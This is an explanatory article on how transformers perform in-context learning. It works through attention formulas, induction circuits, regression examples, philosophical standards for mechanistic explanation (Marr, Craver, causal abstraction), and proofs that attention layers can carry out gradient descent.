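# Mathematical descriptions and mechanisms in explanations of in-context learning

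## In-context learning and how a transformer processes a prompt

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, called the prompt, and predicts what comes next. A large model given the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, livre → book, chien →" will almost certainly continue with "dog", even though the prompt contains neither that word nor an instruction to translate. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) opens with nearly the same example.

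A neural network normally learns a task through training, which changes its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how it turns an input into an output. In this example, the model learns the task from the prompt, which is puzzling because its weights don't change. If the three pairs are replaced with singular and plural nouns, the same weights produce a plural. In-context learning is this kind of improvement on a task from examples or other information in the prompt, with the model's weights fixed.

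The term "in-context learning" comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. Brown and colleagues tested the model with an instruction and no examples (zero-shot), with one example (one-shot), and with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, its accuracy was 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. They described training as an outer loop that changes the weights, and in-context learning as an inner loop that happens within the forward pass, a single run of the input through the network. A footnote leaves open whether the model learns a new task in the inner loop or recognises a pattern from training.

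By late 2026, researchers had found in-context learning well outside language. *Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) showed that two commercial video generators, Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5, improve from examples on tasks as different as tracking body joints and solving mazes, though specialised models still do better. One test, which bears on the footnote, used a colour scramble invented so that the model could not know it from training: the new red value is 255 minus the old blue, green stays the same, and the new blue is the old red shifted by 128, wrapping round at 256. Every prompt spelled out the rule in words. Without an example, Omni 1.1 did about as badly as if it had returned the picture unchanged. One example lowered the error in 31 of 32 prompt layouts for still images, and four examples beat one in 28 of them.

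Hochlehnert and colleagues caution that curves of performance against the number of examples cannot distinguish recognition from inferring a rule without further controlled experiments. A sharp drop in error after one example looks like recognition, since the example establishes what the output should look like, while slow improvement over several examples looks more like inferring a rule.

Researchers also differ over how much the term covers. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, 2024) counts any case in which earlier context non-trivially improves later predictions, which includes learning from a few examples but also much else. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses an equally broad measure, comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. The choice of measure matters for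 explanations because a component could account for most of the improvement over a long text and still contribute little to translating "chien".

### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly all the models discussed here use the transformer architecture, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-3, each vector contains 12,288 numbers.

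That vector is the starting state of the residual stream at its position in the prompt. The model then applies its layers in order (GPT-3 has 96), and each layer reads from the stream, computes a result and adds it back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, since layers pass their results on through it and it does no processing itself. A layer's output stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

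Each layer has attention heads and a feedforward layer (also called an MLP). Attention heads carry information from one position to another. The feedforward layer reads the stream only at the current position and writes back to that same position (*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, 2024). Any information the last position of the translation prompt receives from "chat → cat" must therefore arrive through attention.

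An attention head works with three vectors per position. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three matrices of weights to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

It then compares the query at the current position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up. A large dot product means a good match. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that are positive and sum to one, and the head takes the weighted sum of the values:

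$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The dimension of the key vectors is $d_k$, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. A final matrix $W_O$ converts $r_i$ into the vector that the head adds to the stream. The queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies. Many proofs use linear attention, which drops the softmax and weights each value by the plain dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$.

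The formulas partly explain how a model with fixed weights can treat "chien" differently after different examples. The weight matrices are the same for every prompt, but the model computes the attention weights $A_{ij}$ from the prompt's tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines in-context learning as a process in which the weights are frozen and only the hidden states, the vectors inside the network, change. The architecture does not determine which procedure the model follows to learn from the examples.

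During pretraining, the model predicts the next token at every position in a very large body of text. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps in the direction that most reduces the average penalty. This procedure doesn't specify a rule for using the examples in a prompt. If the trained model has such a rule, it learned it because the rule helped to predict text.

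### An induction circuit, step by step

Researchers know the procedure in detail for one simple pattern. If token A is followed by token B in a text and A appears again later, B is a good guess for the next token. Elhage and colleagues found that small transformers make this guess with two attention heads in different layers, which together form an induction circuit.

In this example, the first A is at position 5, B is at position 6, and the second A is at position 40. At every position, the first of the two heads attends to the previous position. At position 6, it reads from position 5 and adds a record of A to the stream. The stream at position 6 now encodes both that its token is B and that the previous token was A.

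The other head is in a later layer. At position 40, it forms its query from the current token, A. It forms its keys from the part of the stream where the earlier head recorded the preceding token, so the key at position 6 encodes A even though the token there is B. This key matches the query, so the head puts most of its attention weight on position 6. It then copies the identity of B from the value at position 6 to position 40, which raises the probability of B as the next token. If A has not occurred before, no key matches, and the head puts its weight on the first token of the text, where it has almost no effect.

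The arrangement needs at least two layers because the later head uses the earlier head's output. It works for any A and B. Elhage and colleagues ran their model on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right positions.

This circuit would fail on the translation prompt. The last token is an arrow, and earlier arrows preceded "house", "cat" and "book", so exact copying would raise the probability of those wrong answers. Olsson and colleagues propose that large models contain a looser version that matches similar tokens rather than identical ones, and might, for instance, pair words across languages. Their evidence that induction circuits account for most in-context learning is causal in small attention-only models and mainly correlational in large ones.

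### Small models on synthetic tasks, large models on text

Researchers study in-context learning in two settings. In one, they train a small transformer from scratch on an artificial task they designed. In the other, they study a language model already pretrained on text.

The standard artificial task is linear regression, in the form that Garg and colleagues gave it. For each prompt they draw a random vector $w$ and random inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_k$ and $x_{\text{query}}$, each with $d = 20$ entries from a normal distribution. The outputs are $y_i = w \cdot x_i$. The prompt is

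$$(x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x_{\text{query}})$$

and the right answer is $w \cdot x_{\text{query}}$. (The vector $w$ belongs to the task and has nothing to do with the weights of the network.) Since every prompt comes with a new $w$, the network cannot store the answer during training and has to work it out from the examples. The network itself is tiny by the standards of language models: 12 layers and 9.5 million weights. It takes vectors in place of words, and Garg and colleagues never train it on text. They say that a model can learn a class of functions in context if its average error on such prompts stays below a chosen bound. That definition concerns outputs only, and any method that gets the answers right satisfies it.

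Different methods can produce the same answer, so the answer alone may not be enough to tell which method was used. Let $d = 2$ and take two examples, $x_1 = (1, 0)$ with $y_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = (0, 1)$ with $y_2 = -1$, and the query $(3, 1)$. One method solves for $w$, which gives $(2, -1)$, and takes its dot product with the query to get $2 \times 3 - 1 \times 1 = 5$. Another method, which never finds $w$, multiplies each $y_i$ by the dot product of $x_i$ with the query and adds the results, which also gives $2 \times 3 + (-1) \times 1 = 5$.

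If the second example changes to $x_2 = (1, 1)$, so that $y_2 = 1$, solving for $w$ still gives 5, but the other method gives $2 \times 3 + 1 \times 4 = 10$. The two methods agreed before only because the original inputs were perpendicular and of length one. A function is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an algorithm is a particular series of steps that computes it. Two algorithms can compute the same function on one set of inputs but different functions on a wider set.

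The regression setting is attractive because researchers know exactly what the network trained on and what the best possible answer is, and can change either. With a pretrained language model, nobody outside the developer can be sure which tasks the training text contained, so good performance after three examples may reflect learning or recall. Results from one setting may not hold in the other. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) therefore runs both kinds of experiment, training small transformers on each task and then giving five pretrained models a description of the task with three solved examples.

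de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tried to bring some of that control to pretrained models. The study gave GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 nine formal tasks, such as deciding whether a string of binary digits has an even number of zeros or whether a list of moves leads out of a maze. The data used as little natural language as possible, which forced the models to rely on the examples, and the main results rest on 1.89 million predictions per model. The standard for learning came from computational learning theory: a learner has learnt a task if its error stays low even when the test inputs follow a different distribution from the examples.

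By that standard the results were mixed. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and peaked at 50 to 100, far more than the handful people usually associate with in-context learning. With enough examples, replacing the instructions with random words or shuffling the examples made little difference. But accuracy fell as the test inputs moved away from the distribution of the examples, most steeply when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy also differed widely between closely related tasks. The models averaged 94% at spotting a fixed pattern in a string (the ceiling was 95%, because de Wynter had mislabelled one item in twenty) but only 63% at checking a path through a maze, although a very simple kind of automaton can do either task. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, though not a robust form of it. The four models date from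 2023 and 2024, and the study leaves out reasoning models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

de Wynter also draws a conclusion about what goes on inside: the models pick up statistical regularities of the prompt and miss the relations that define the task. That may well be right. Yet the experiments record only answers, and more than one internal procedure could produce the same table of accuracies.

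Much of the theoretical literature claims that a transformer given examples carries out an established learning algorithm, with gradient descent the best-known candidate. Papers usually say that the model "implements" the algorithm, which can mean different things. It can mean that some choice of weights would make a transformer run the algorithm, whether or not training ever finds those weights. It can mean that a trained model gives the same answers as the algorithm on the inputs tested. Or it can mean that researchers have located the algorithm's steps inside a trained model and changed its answers by interfering with them.

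## What a mechanistic explanation has to show

Neuroscientists and psychologists faced a version of this problem long before transformers existed. They could observe what people and animals did, but had to infer what went on inside. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) distinguished three levels for understanding any information-processing system, and researchers now apply them to neural networks too.

The first level, which Marr called the computational level, is the problem the system solves, including what the ideal solution would be. The second is the algorithm, meaning the representations and steps that lead to the solution. The third is the implementation, the physical parts that carry out the steps. The course notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis* illustrate the three levels with a cash register. The problem is addition, which has its own rules (for example, the order of the items doesn't affect the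 total). The algorithm is to add the last digits first and carry if the sum exceeds 9, and the implementation is wires and transistors.

Marr thought the problem was largely independent of the algorithm and the hardware, because the task alone determines it. The algorithm depends on both the problem and the hardware. Marr's example was an image-processing filter that exists as a formula, as a silicon chip and, at least roughly, as part of the retina. The function is the same in all three, but we wouldn't expect the chip and the retina to have the same circuits.

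In Garg and colleagues' regression task, the ideal solution is least squares, the linear fit that minimises the sum of squared errors. Much of the research on in-context learning consists of equivalence results, which state that a model gives the same outputs as a known procedure under certain conditions. Such a result can identify the problem the network solves without identifying the algorithm it uses.

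Researchers can read every weight and activation in a transformer, so its implementation is less mysterious than a brain's. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, researchers in a sense already know all the causal facts. They still lack an algorithm that people can understand and that correctly describes what those billions of numbers do.

### Two ways to fit a line

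A regression with one unknown is small enough to compare two algorithms step by step. Take the data points $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$ and the model $y = wx$. No single $w$ fits both points exactly. The least-squares value has a closed form, a formula that gives it in one go:

$$w = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2} = \frac{1 \times 2 + 2 \times 3}{1^2 + 2^2} = \frac{8}{5} = 1.6$$

Gradient descent gets there in steps. It starts from $w = 0$ and works on half the squared error, $\tfrac12[(w-2)^2 + (2w-3)^2]$, whose slope at $w$ is $5w - 8$. With a step size of 0.1, each step replaces $w$ with

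$$w - 0.1\,(5w - 8) = 0.5w + 0.8$$

This gives 0.8, then 1.2, then 1.4, and each further step halves the remaining distance to 1.6. After ten steps $w$ is 1.598. For a new input of 4, gradient descent then predicts 6.394 and the closed form predicts 6.4, so predictions rounded to one decimal place cannot distinguish the two methods. But only gradient descent computes 0.8 and 1.2 along the way.

If we multiply the inputs by 3 and leave the outputs alone, as if $x$ were measured in feet rather than yards, the closed form gives $24/45 = 0.533$, which is the old answer in the new units. For gradient descent, the slope is now $45w - 24$, and each step replaces $w$ with $2.4 - 3.5w$.

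| | Original inputs | Inputs multiplied by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed form | 1.6 | 0.533 |
| Gradient descent, step 1 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Step 2 | 1.2 | −6.0 |
| Step 3 | 1.4 | 23.4 |
| Step 4 | 1.5 | −79.5 |

Every step now overshoots the answer and lands 3.5 times as far away on the other side. Gradient descent converges on this problem only if the step size times $\sum x_i^2$ is below 2, which here means multiplying the inputs by less than 2. A researcher who multiplied them by 1.5 would see no breakdown, because gradient descent would converge faster than on the original inputs.

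A large enough change of inputs can therefore rule out one of the two algorithms. It can't establish that a network takes the steps of the other. For these data, the result of $k$ steps of gradient descent from zero also has a closed form:

$$w_k = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2}\left(1 - \Bigl(1 - 0.1\sum x_i^2\Bigr)^k\right)$$

A network that evaluated this formula directly for $k = 2$ would return −6.0 on the larger inputs, as gradient descent does, without computing 2.4. It would match gradient descent on every input, including those where gradient descent fails.

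### How it could work and how it does work

Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) makes the same point about people. Two sticks with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply. Sliding one along the other adds their lengths, and the logarithm of 2 plus the logarithm of 3 gives the logarithm of 6. The sticks give the same answers as people, but most people don't multiply that way. Craver calls a model phenomenally adequate if it reproduces the inputs and outputs closely enough for one's purposes. A how-possibly model also includes a conjectured set of parts that could produce the behaviour. A how-actually model describes the parts that do produce it.

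Craver's main case is the set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the action potential, the brief electrical pulse of a nerve cell. The equations reproduced the pulse's shape, speed and threshold, among other features. In one equation, sodium flow depends on the term $m^3h$. Hodgkin and Huxley could read this term as the probability that three particles in the cell membrane had moved into place and that a fourth was not blocking the way. But they had chosen it because it fitted the curves. They wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism", and they thought that equations of a very different form would have fitted equally well.

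On Craver's account, the explanation came later, when other researchers isolated the protein channels that let sodium and potassium through the membrane and learned how they open and close. Some features of the equations turned out to match features of the channels imperfectly, and Craver attributes this match to luck.

A proof that some transformer could run gradient descent is likewise a how-possibly result. Craver also warns about filler terms such as "encode" and "process", which name a role in a mechanism without saying what fills it, and "implements" can be a filler term too.

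Craver gives a practical reason to want more than a model that predicts well. Someone who knows the mechanism can tell when the usual relation between inputs and outputs will change or break down, and so has more control. For example, someone who knows about sodium channels can understand why tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks them, stops the nerve pulse. In the regression example, someone who knew that a network took gradient steps of fixed size could predict that large inputs would ruin its answers.

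Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this view into a requirement called the model-to-mechanism mapping, or 3M. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes it in full. 3M requires that the variables in the model correspond to components, activities or other features of the real mechanism, and that the mathematical dependencies among those variables correspond to causal relations among the components. The claim that a transformer runs gradient descent meets this requirement only if something inside the network corresponds to the successive values of $w$, and each causes the next.

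Taken literally, 3M may require too close a match. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes a looser version by Cao and Yamins (2024), called 3M++, which allows abstraction and doesn't require the model's internal structure to be identical to the system's. Under 3M++, a transformer could qualify even if it spread each value of $w$ over hundreds of activations.

Interpretability researchers have not settled on one standard for mechanistic explanations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says explanations should concern the network itself, refer to things that exist in it, trace causes and be falsifiable. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says the field still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description" and refers readers to Geiger's work on the question.

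### Matching interventions

That work provides the most exact statement so far of what the mapping has to achieve. Geiger and colleagues treat both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each from others. An alignment assigns a group of the network's variables to each variable in the algorithm, and translates the values of the group into a value of that variable. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing its counterpart in the network always have matching effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

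$$\tau\bigl(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\bigr) = \mathrm{Run}\bigl(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm and $i$ is a change to the network. The function $\omega$ maps $i$ to the corresponding change to the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's state into the algorithm's terms. Changing the network, running it and translating its state must give the same result as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running that.

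Their standard example is a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then whether the two results agree. For two squares followed by a triangle and a pentagon, the right answer is "false". To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers can also run it on an input whose second pair is two triangles, and copy the activations that supposedly record "the second pair matches" from that run into the first one. If the proposed algorithm is right, the answer changes to "true", even though the input still contains a triangle and a pentagon.

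Researchers can replace an internal activation with the one from another input to see whether the output changes to match. Most of the literature on language models calls this activation patching, and Geiger and colleagues call it an interchange intervention. Geiger and colleagues score a proposed algorithm by the proportion of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If both runs use the same input, the swap changes nothing and the score is the rate at which the outputs agree. Comparing outputs alone is therefore a special case of this test.

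Finding the right activations can be difficult. In a network that Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand, the variable for the first pair corresponds to two neurons, one computing $x_1 - x_2$ and the other $x_2 - x_1$, with negative results set to zero. The two neurons are equal exactly when the inputs are. In a network trained on a version of the task, researchers found no such group of neurons, but they did find the algorithm's variables after rotating the space of activations in a layer, so that each variable corresponded to certain directions in that space rather than particular neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard treat causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient, because a contrived enough translation can match almost any algorithm to a network that solves the task.

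In the regression example, swapping an activation between runs can distinguish three accounts that give the same outputs for the intact network. Suppose a network returns $w = 1.5$ for the original data, and someone claims it takes four steps of gradient descent. We also run it on $(1, 4)$ and $(2, 6)$, where gradient descent goes through 1.6, 2.4, 2.8 and 3.0. We then copy the activation that supposedly holds the second value, 2.4, into the run on the original data, where it replaces 1.2. If the claim is right, the two remaining steps go from 2.4 to 2.0 and then to an output of 1.8. If the activation is a by-product that nothing later in the network depends on, the output stays at 1.5. If it instead holds $\sum x_i y_i$, which is 8 for the original data and 16 for the other, and the network uses the formula for $w_k$, the output doubles to 3.0.

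Whether two networks run the same algorithm also depends on how much detail the description includes. Small networks trained to add numbers that wrap round, like hours on a dial, place each number on a circle. One circuit, the "clock", adds the two numbers' angles, while another, the "pizza", averages their points. On a 12-hour dial, $3 + 3$ and $1 + 5$ both make 6. In the simplest case, the clock circuit gets $(-1, 0)$ for both sums, while the pizza circuit gets $(0, 1)$ for the first and $(0, 0.5)$ for the second.

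Researchers took these to be different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets you find a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each group of neurons responds to a set of candidate answers, and the right answer is the one that all the sets share. I see no conflict between the two findings.

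The circuits narrow down the answer in the same way but compute different intermediate values, so anyone who claims that two networks share an algorithm has to state which variables that algorithm contains.

### A ladder of claims

These distinctions yield a series of claims about a trained model and a known procedure, each stronger than the one before.

1. A transformer with suitable weights could carry out the procedure.
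2. The trained model's outputs match those of the procedure on the inputs tested. On the original data, ten steps of gradient descent and the closed form both pass.
3. The outputs still match under distribution shift, when the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs. Multiplying the inputs by 3 separates gradient descent from the closed form, but not from the formula for $w_k$. Craver likewise asks that an explanation cover the conditions under which a phenomenon changes or fails to occur, including artificial ones that arise only in a laboratory.
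4. The procedure's intermediate results are present inside the model. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple model trained to read a quantity from the activations.
5. The model uses those intermediate results. Changing one of them changes the output by the amount that the procedure predicts, as with the 1.8 above.
6. The account covers most of the behaviour.

Finding information in a network does not show that the network uses it. In the regression example, the values 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4 are 50%, 75% and 87.5% of the final answer, 1.6, and those percentages stay the same as long as $\sum x_i^2$ does. A probe could therefore read all three from a network that had only computed 1.6. Varying the size of the inputs between prompts would remove this particular coincidence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network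 in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give three conditions for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about that thing, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can be wrong. Swapping in a state that misrepresents the input tests the last two conditions together. If they hold, the output should be wrong in the way the false state implies.

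A mechanistic explanation can be correct but incomplete, because a network can contain more than one mechanism for the same task. McCracken and colleagues mention earlier work in which Zhong and colleagues found clock and pizza circuits side by side in one network. Someone who had found only the clock circuit and confirmed it by intervention would have correctly explained part of what the network did.

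### Explaining without the parts

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, argue that explanation does not require climbing this ladder, because an account of the problem a system solves can explain its behaviour even when its algorithm is unclear. Their main example comes from McCoy and colleagues (2024), who reasoned from the training objective alone that a model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where frequency should not matter. GPT-4's results matched this prediction. When it counted the letters in a list, its accuracy was 97% if the answer was 30 and 17% if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. When it decoded a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51% for likely sentences and 13% for unlikely strings of words.

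GPT-4 was released in 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to how well current models count. The prediction is still impressive because it was made without examining the model's internals, and a list of attention heads probably would not have suggested it.

Some philosophers go further and deny that every good explanation in neuroscience cites a mechanism. Kaplan and Craver hold that a mathematical model of the brain must satisfy 3M to explain anything, and that it explains more when it includes more relevant detail. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, responds with a mathematical model that neuroscientists use in explanations but that doesn't fit the mechanist framework. Ross sees it as what Robert Batterman calls a minimal model, which explains why physically different systems behave alike by showing that their differences don't matter. On this view, adding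 detail about any one system would make the explanation worse.

Some operations recur across the brain, such as normalisation, in which a neuron's response is divided by the activity of its neighbours. Efficient-coding explanations account for these operations by what they achieve, which is transmitting information efficiently. Wajnerman Paz (2017) accepts that this implies more than one kind of explanation, but argues that having more than one kind is compatible with some of the mechanists' general claims.

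The same argument applies to in-context learning. If transformers of different sizes, trained from different random starting weights, all make predictions close to those of least squares, the circuit of one of them cannot explain why the others do too. The training objective might explain this, because it penalises every departure from the best prediction. Bayesian accounts of in-context learning use the same idea.

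That explains why the outputs come close to least squares, but we can't infer from it how a given network computes them, and the problem-level account can mislead someone about this. Someone who knew only that a network approximated least squares on ordinary inputs would expect 0.533 after the inputs were tripled, and would be badly wrong if the network took two gradient steps. Ku and colleagues recommend using departures from the ideal solution to find behaviour that needs explaining at another level. An answer of −6.0 would be such a departure, and its size would give a researcher a good idea of which algorithm to look for.

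## Proofs that a transformer can run a known learning algorithm

The weakest of these claims is that a transformer with suitable weights could carry out a known procedure. A few lines of algebra prove this for gradient descent. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) gives the simplest version, which needs only one head of linear attention.

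### One gradient step in one attention layer

Put each example into a single token, $(x_i, y_i)$, and the query into a last token with an empty slot for the answer, $(x_{\text{query}}, 0)$. Choose $W_K$ and $W_Q$ so that they keep the input and discard the label, and $W_V$ so that it keeps the label and discards the input. If $W_O$ then multiplies the weighted sum of the values by a number $\eta$ and writes it into the empty slot, the layer's prediction is

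$$\hat y = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}})$$

The gradient of half the squared error, $\tfrac12\sum_i (w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2$, is $\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$. At $w = 0$ this equals $-\sum_i y_i x_i$, so one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives $w_1 = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction $w_1 \cdot x_{\text{query}}$ is the formula above.

We can check this on the two data points used earlier, $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$, with a step size of 0.1 and a query of 3. The attention layer multiplies the query by each input, which gives 3 and 6, and returns $0.1 \times (3 \times 2 + 6 \times 3) = 2.4$. One step of gradient descent from $w = 0$ gives $w = 0.8$, which predicts $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$. The least-squares prediction is 4.8, so one step covers half the distance to it.

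The layer arrives at 2.4 without computing 0.8. It adds up the labels, each weighted by the similarity of its input to the query, a method statisticians call kernel smoothing. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves point out that, for a single layer, a step of gradient descent and a similarity-weighted sum of labels are the same arithmetic described in two ways.

They consider the second description too limited because it doesn't cover stacked layers. In the full construction, each layer also subtracts its new prediction for each example from that example's label, leaving the remaining error. In our example, the labels 2 and 3 become 1.2 and 1.4. The next layer applies the same formula to these errors and adds $0.1 \times (3 \times 1.2 + 6 \times 1.4) = 1.2$ to the prediction. The total is 3.6, which matches gradient descent's prediction after two steps, when $w = 1.2$. A stack of $K$ layers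 can carry out $K$ steps this way, with the progress stored in the labels rather than in $w$. If a transformer uses this mechanism, the errors at the positions of the examples should therefore shrink from layer to layer.

### The weights that training finds

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single layer of linear attention on regression prompts, each with a new $w$ and ten examples. Each input had ten entries between −1 and 1. They compared the trained layer with one they had built by hand as above, using the step size that worked best over 10,000 tasks.

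On another 10,000 tasks, they measured the distance between the two layers' predictions. They also compared the layers' sensitivities by direction (cosine similarity) and by distance. A layer's sensitivity is how much its prediction changes with each entry of the query. Such a layer's prediction is linear in the query, so its sensitivity is the $w$ that it effectively uses. The two layers agreed almost perfectly on all three measures.

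These measures concern only outputs, and von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms could still differ, so they also compared the weights. Doubling one matrix product in the layer and halving the other leaves the output unchanged. After they corrected for this, the trained matrices looked the same as the hand-built ones. A layer with the average of the two sets of weights also had the same error as either. When they widened the range of the inputs, the errors of the trained layer and of gradient descent grew together. They also applied the trained layer 50 times in a row, although it had been trained to be applied only once. Without scaling, both it and gradient descent diverged, but with each update scaled by 0.75, their errors fell along the same curve.

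For one linear layer, this is very strong evidence, because layers with the same weights perform the same computation.

The match is looser in networks that are more like a real transformer. Trained two-layer networks did better than two steps of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant, GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step so that gradient descent converges faster. To match a network with five different layers, they had to tune a step size and a second parameter for each layer, and averaging the weights with their simple correction for scale now raised the error. A procedure with ten adjustable numbers is easier to fit to a network than one with a single step size, so agreement is weaker evidence here.

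A single head of softmax attention could not match gradient descent. When the scores are small, softmax gives each example a weight roughly proportional to one plus its score, and the constant adds a term to the prediction that gradient descent does not have. A second head can subtract this term, and two-head networks learned weights that largely did so. They came much closer to gradient descent but were still slightly less accurate. Layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream in standard transformers, also made the match worse.

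The construction also assumes that each input shares a token with its label. Most prompts put the two in separate tokens, so von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on that format. Its first layer apparently learned to copy each label to the position of its input, and the network as a whole matched one step of gradient descent, not two. They could train it only when the first layer used softmax. A GPT-style model would have to copy each input to the position of its label instead, because it can only read earlier positions.

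### Existence theorems

The construction proves that suitable weights exist. In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved the same for many more methods, including least squares, ridge regression (which also penalises large weights), the Lasso (which favours solutions with few non-zero weights), logistic regression for yes-or-no labels, and gradient descent on a two-layer neural network. For a broad class of smooth problems, they constructed a transformer with $L+1$ layers that approximates $L$ steps of gradient descent, with error that grows only in proportion to $L$.

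Bai and colleagues also prove that a single transformer can select between methods. In one construction, it uses a summary statistic of the examples to select either regression or classification. In another, it runs ridge regression with several penalty strengths on some of the examples, tests the results on the rest and keeps the best. They also trained a transformer on prompts with two different noise levels. It came close to the lowest possible error on both, which ridge regression with any single penalty strength could not do. This result is consistent with the second construction, but a network that estimated the noise directly and adjusted its predictions could also have produced it.

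These proofs replace softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero, which Bai and colleagues regard as a technical convenience. The proofs also add entries to each token to mark whether it is an example or the query.

An existence theorem requires no assumption about training, so we can't infer from it which algorithm training will produce. If the same architecture can run least squares, the Lasso and gradient descent, its ability to run one of them is little reason to think that it does.

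### Optimality theorems

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves the more informative result that, for one layer of linear attention, the weights with the lowest training error carry out the procedure. The proof assumes that the entries of the inputs and of $w$ are independent and standard normal, and that the labels contain normally distributed noise.

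Under these assumptions, the best predictor is ridge regression. The proof first shows that the layer's expected error is a constant plus the average squared distance between the $w$ that the layer effectively uses and the ridge solution. The layer can't compute that solution, because doing so requires inverting a matrix built from the inputs, and linear attention can only multiply and add. The closest it can get is a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$, which is the result of one gradient descent step starting at $w = 0$. The theorem also gives the best step size.

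Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, allow the inputs to vary more in some directions than in others, and leave out the noise. The best layer then takes a preconditioned step, which means that it multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix first. With many examples, this matrix is close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix, so the layer takes longer steps in directions where the inputs vary little. If the inputs vary equally in all $d$ directions, with variance one, the matrix reduces to a single number, and for $n$ examples the layer uses

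$$w_1 = \frac{n}{n+d+1}\cdot\frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i$$

With 20 dimensions, as in Garg and colleagues' experiments, and 40 examples, the first factor is $40/61$, or about 0.66. The layer's squared error is then about a third of what it would be if it always predicted zero. Least squares would make no error, since 40 noise-free examples are more than enough to determine $w$. The best layer of this kind is therefore a poor learner, and the theorem can't explain the 12-layer network of Garg and colleagues, whose predictions were close to those of least squares.

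Mahankali and colleagues also show that when a random neural network generates the labels, the best layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression problem, given some symmetry conditions. They attribute this to the architecture, which prevents the layer from exploiting more complicated structure in the labels. Gradient descent is therefore optimal partly because a single linear layer can compute little else.

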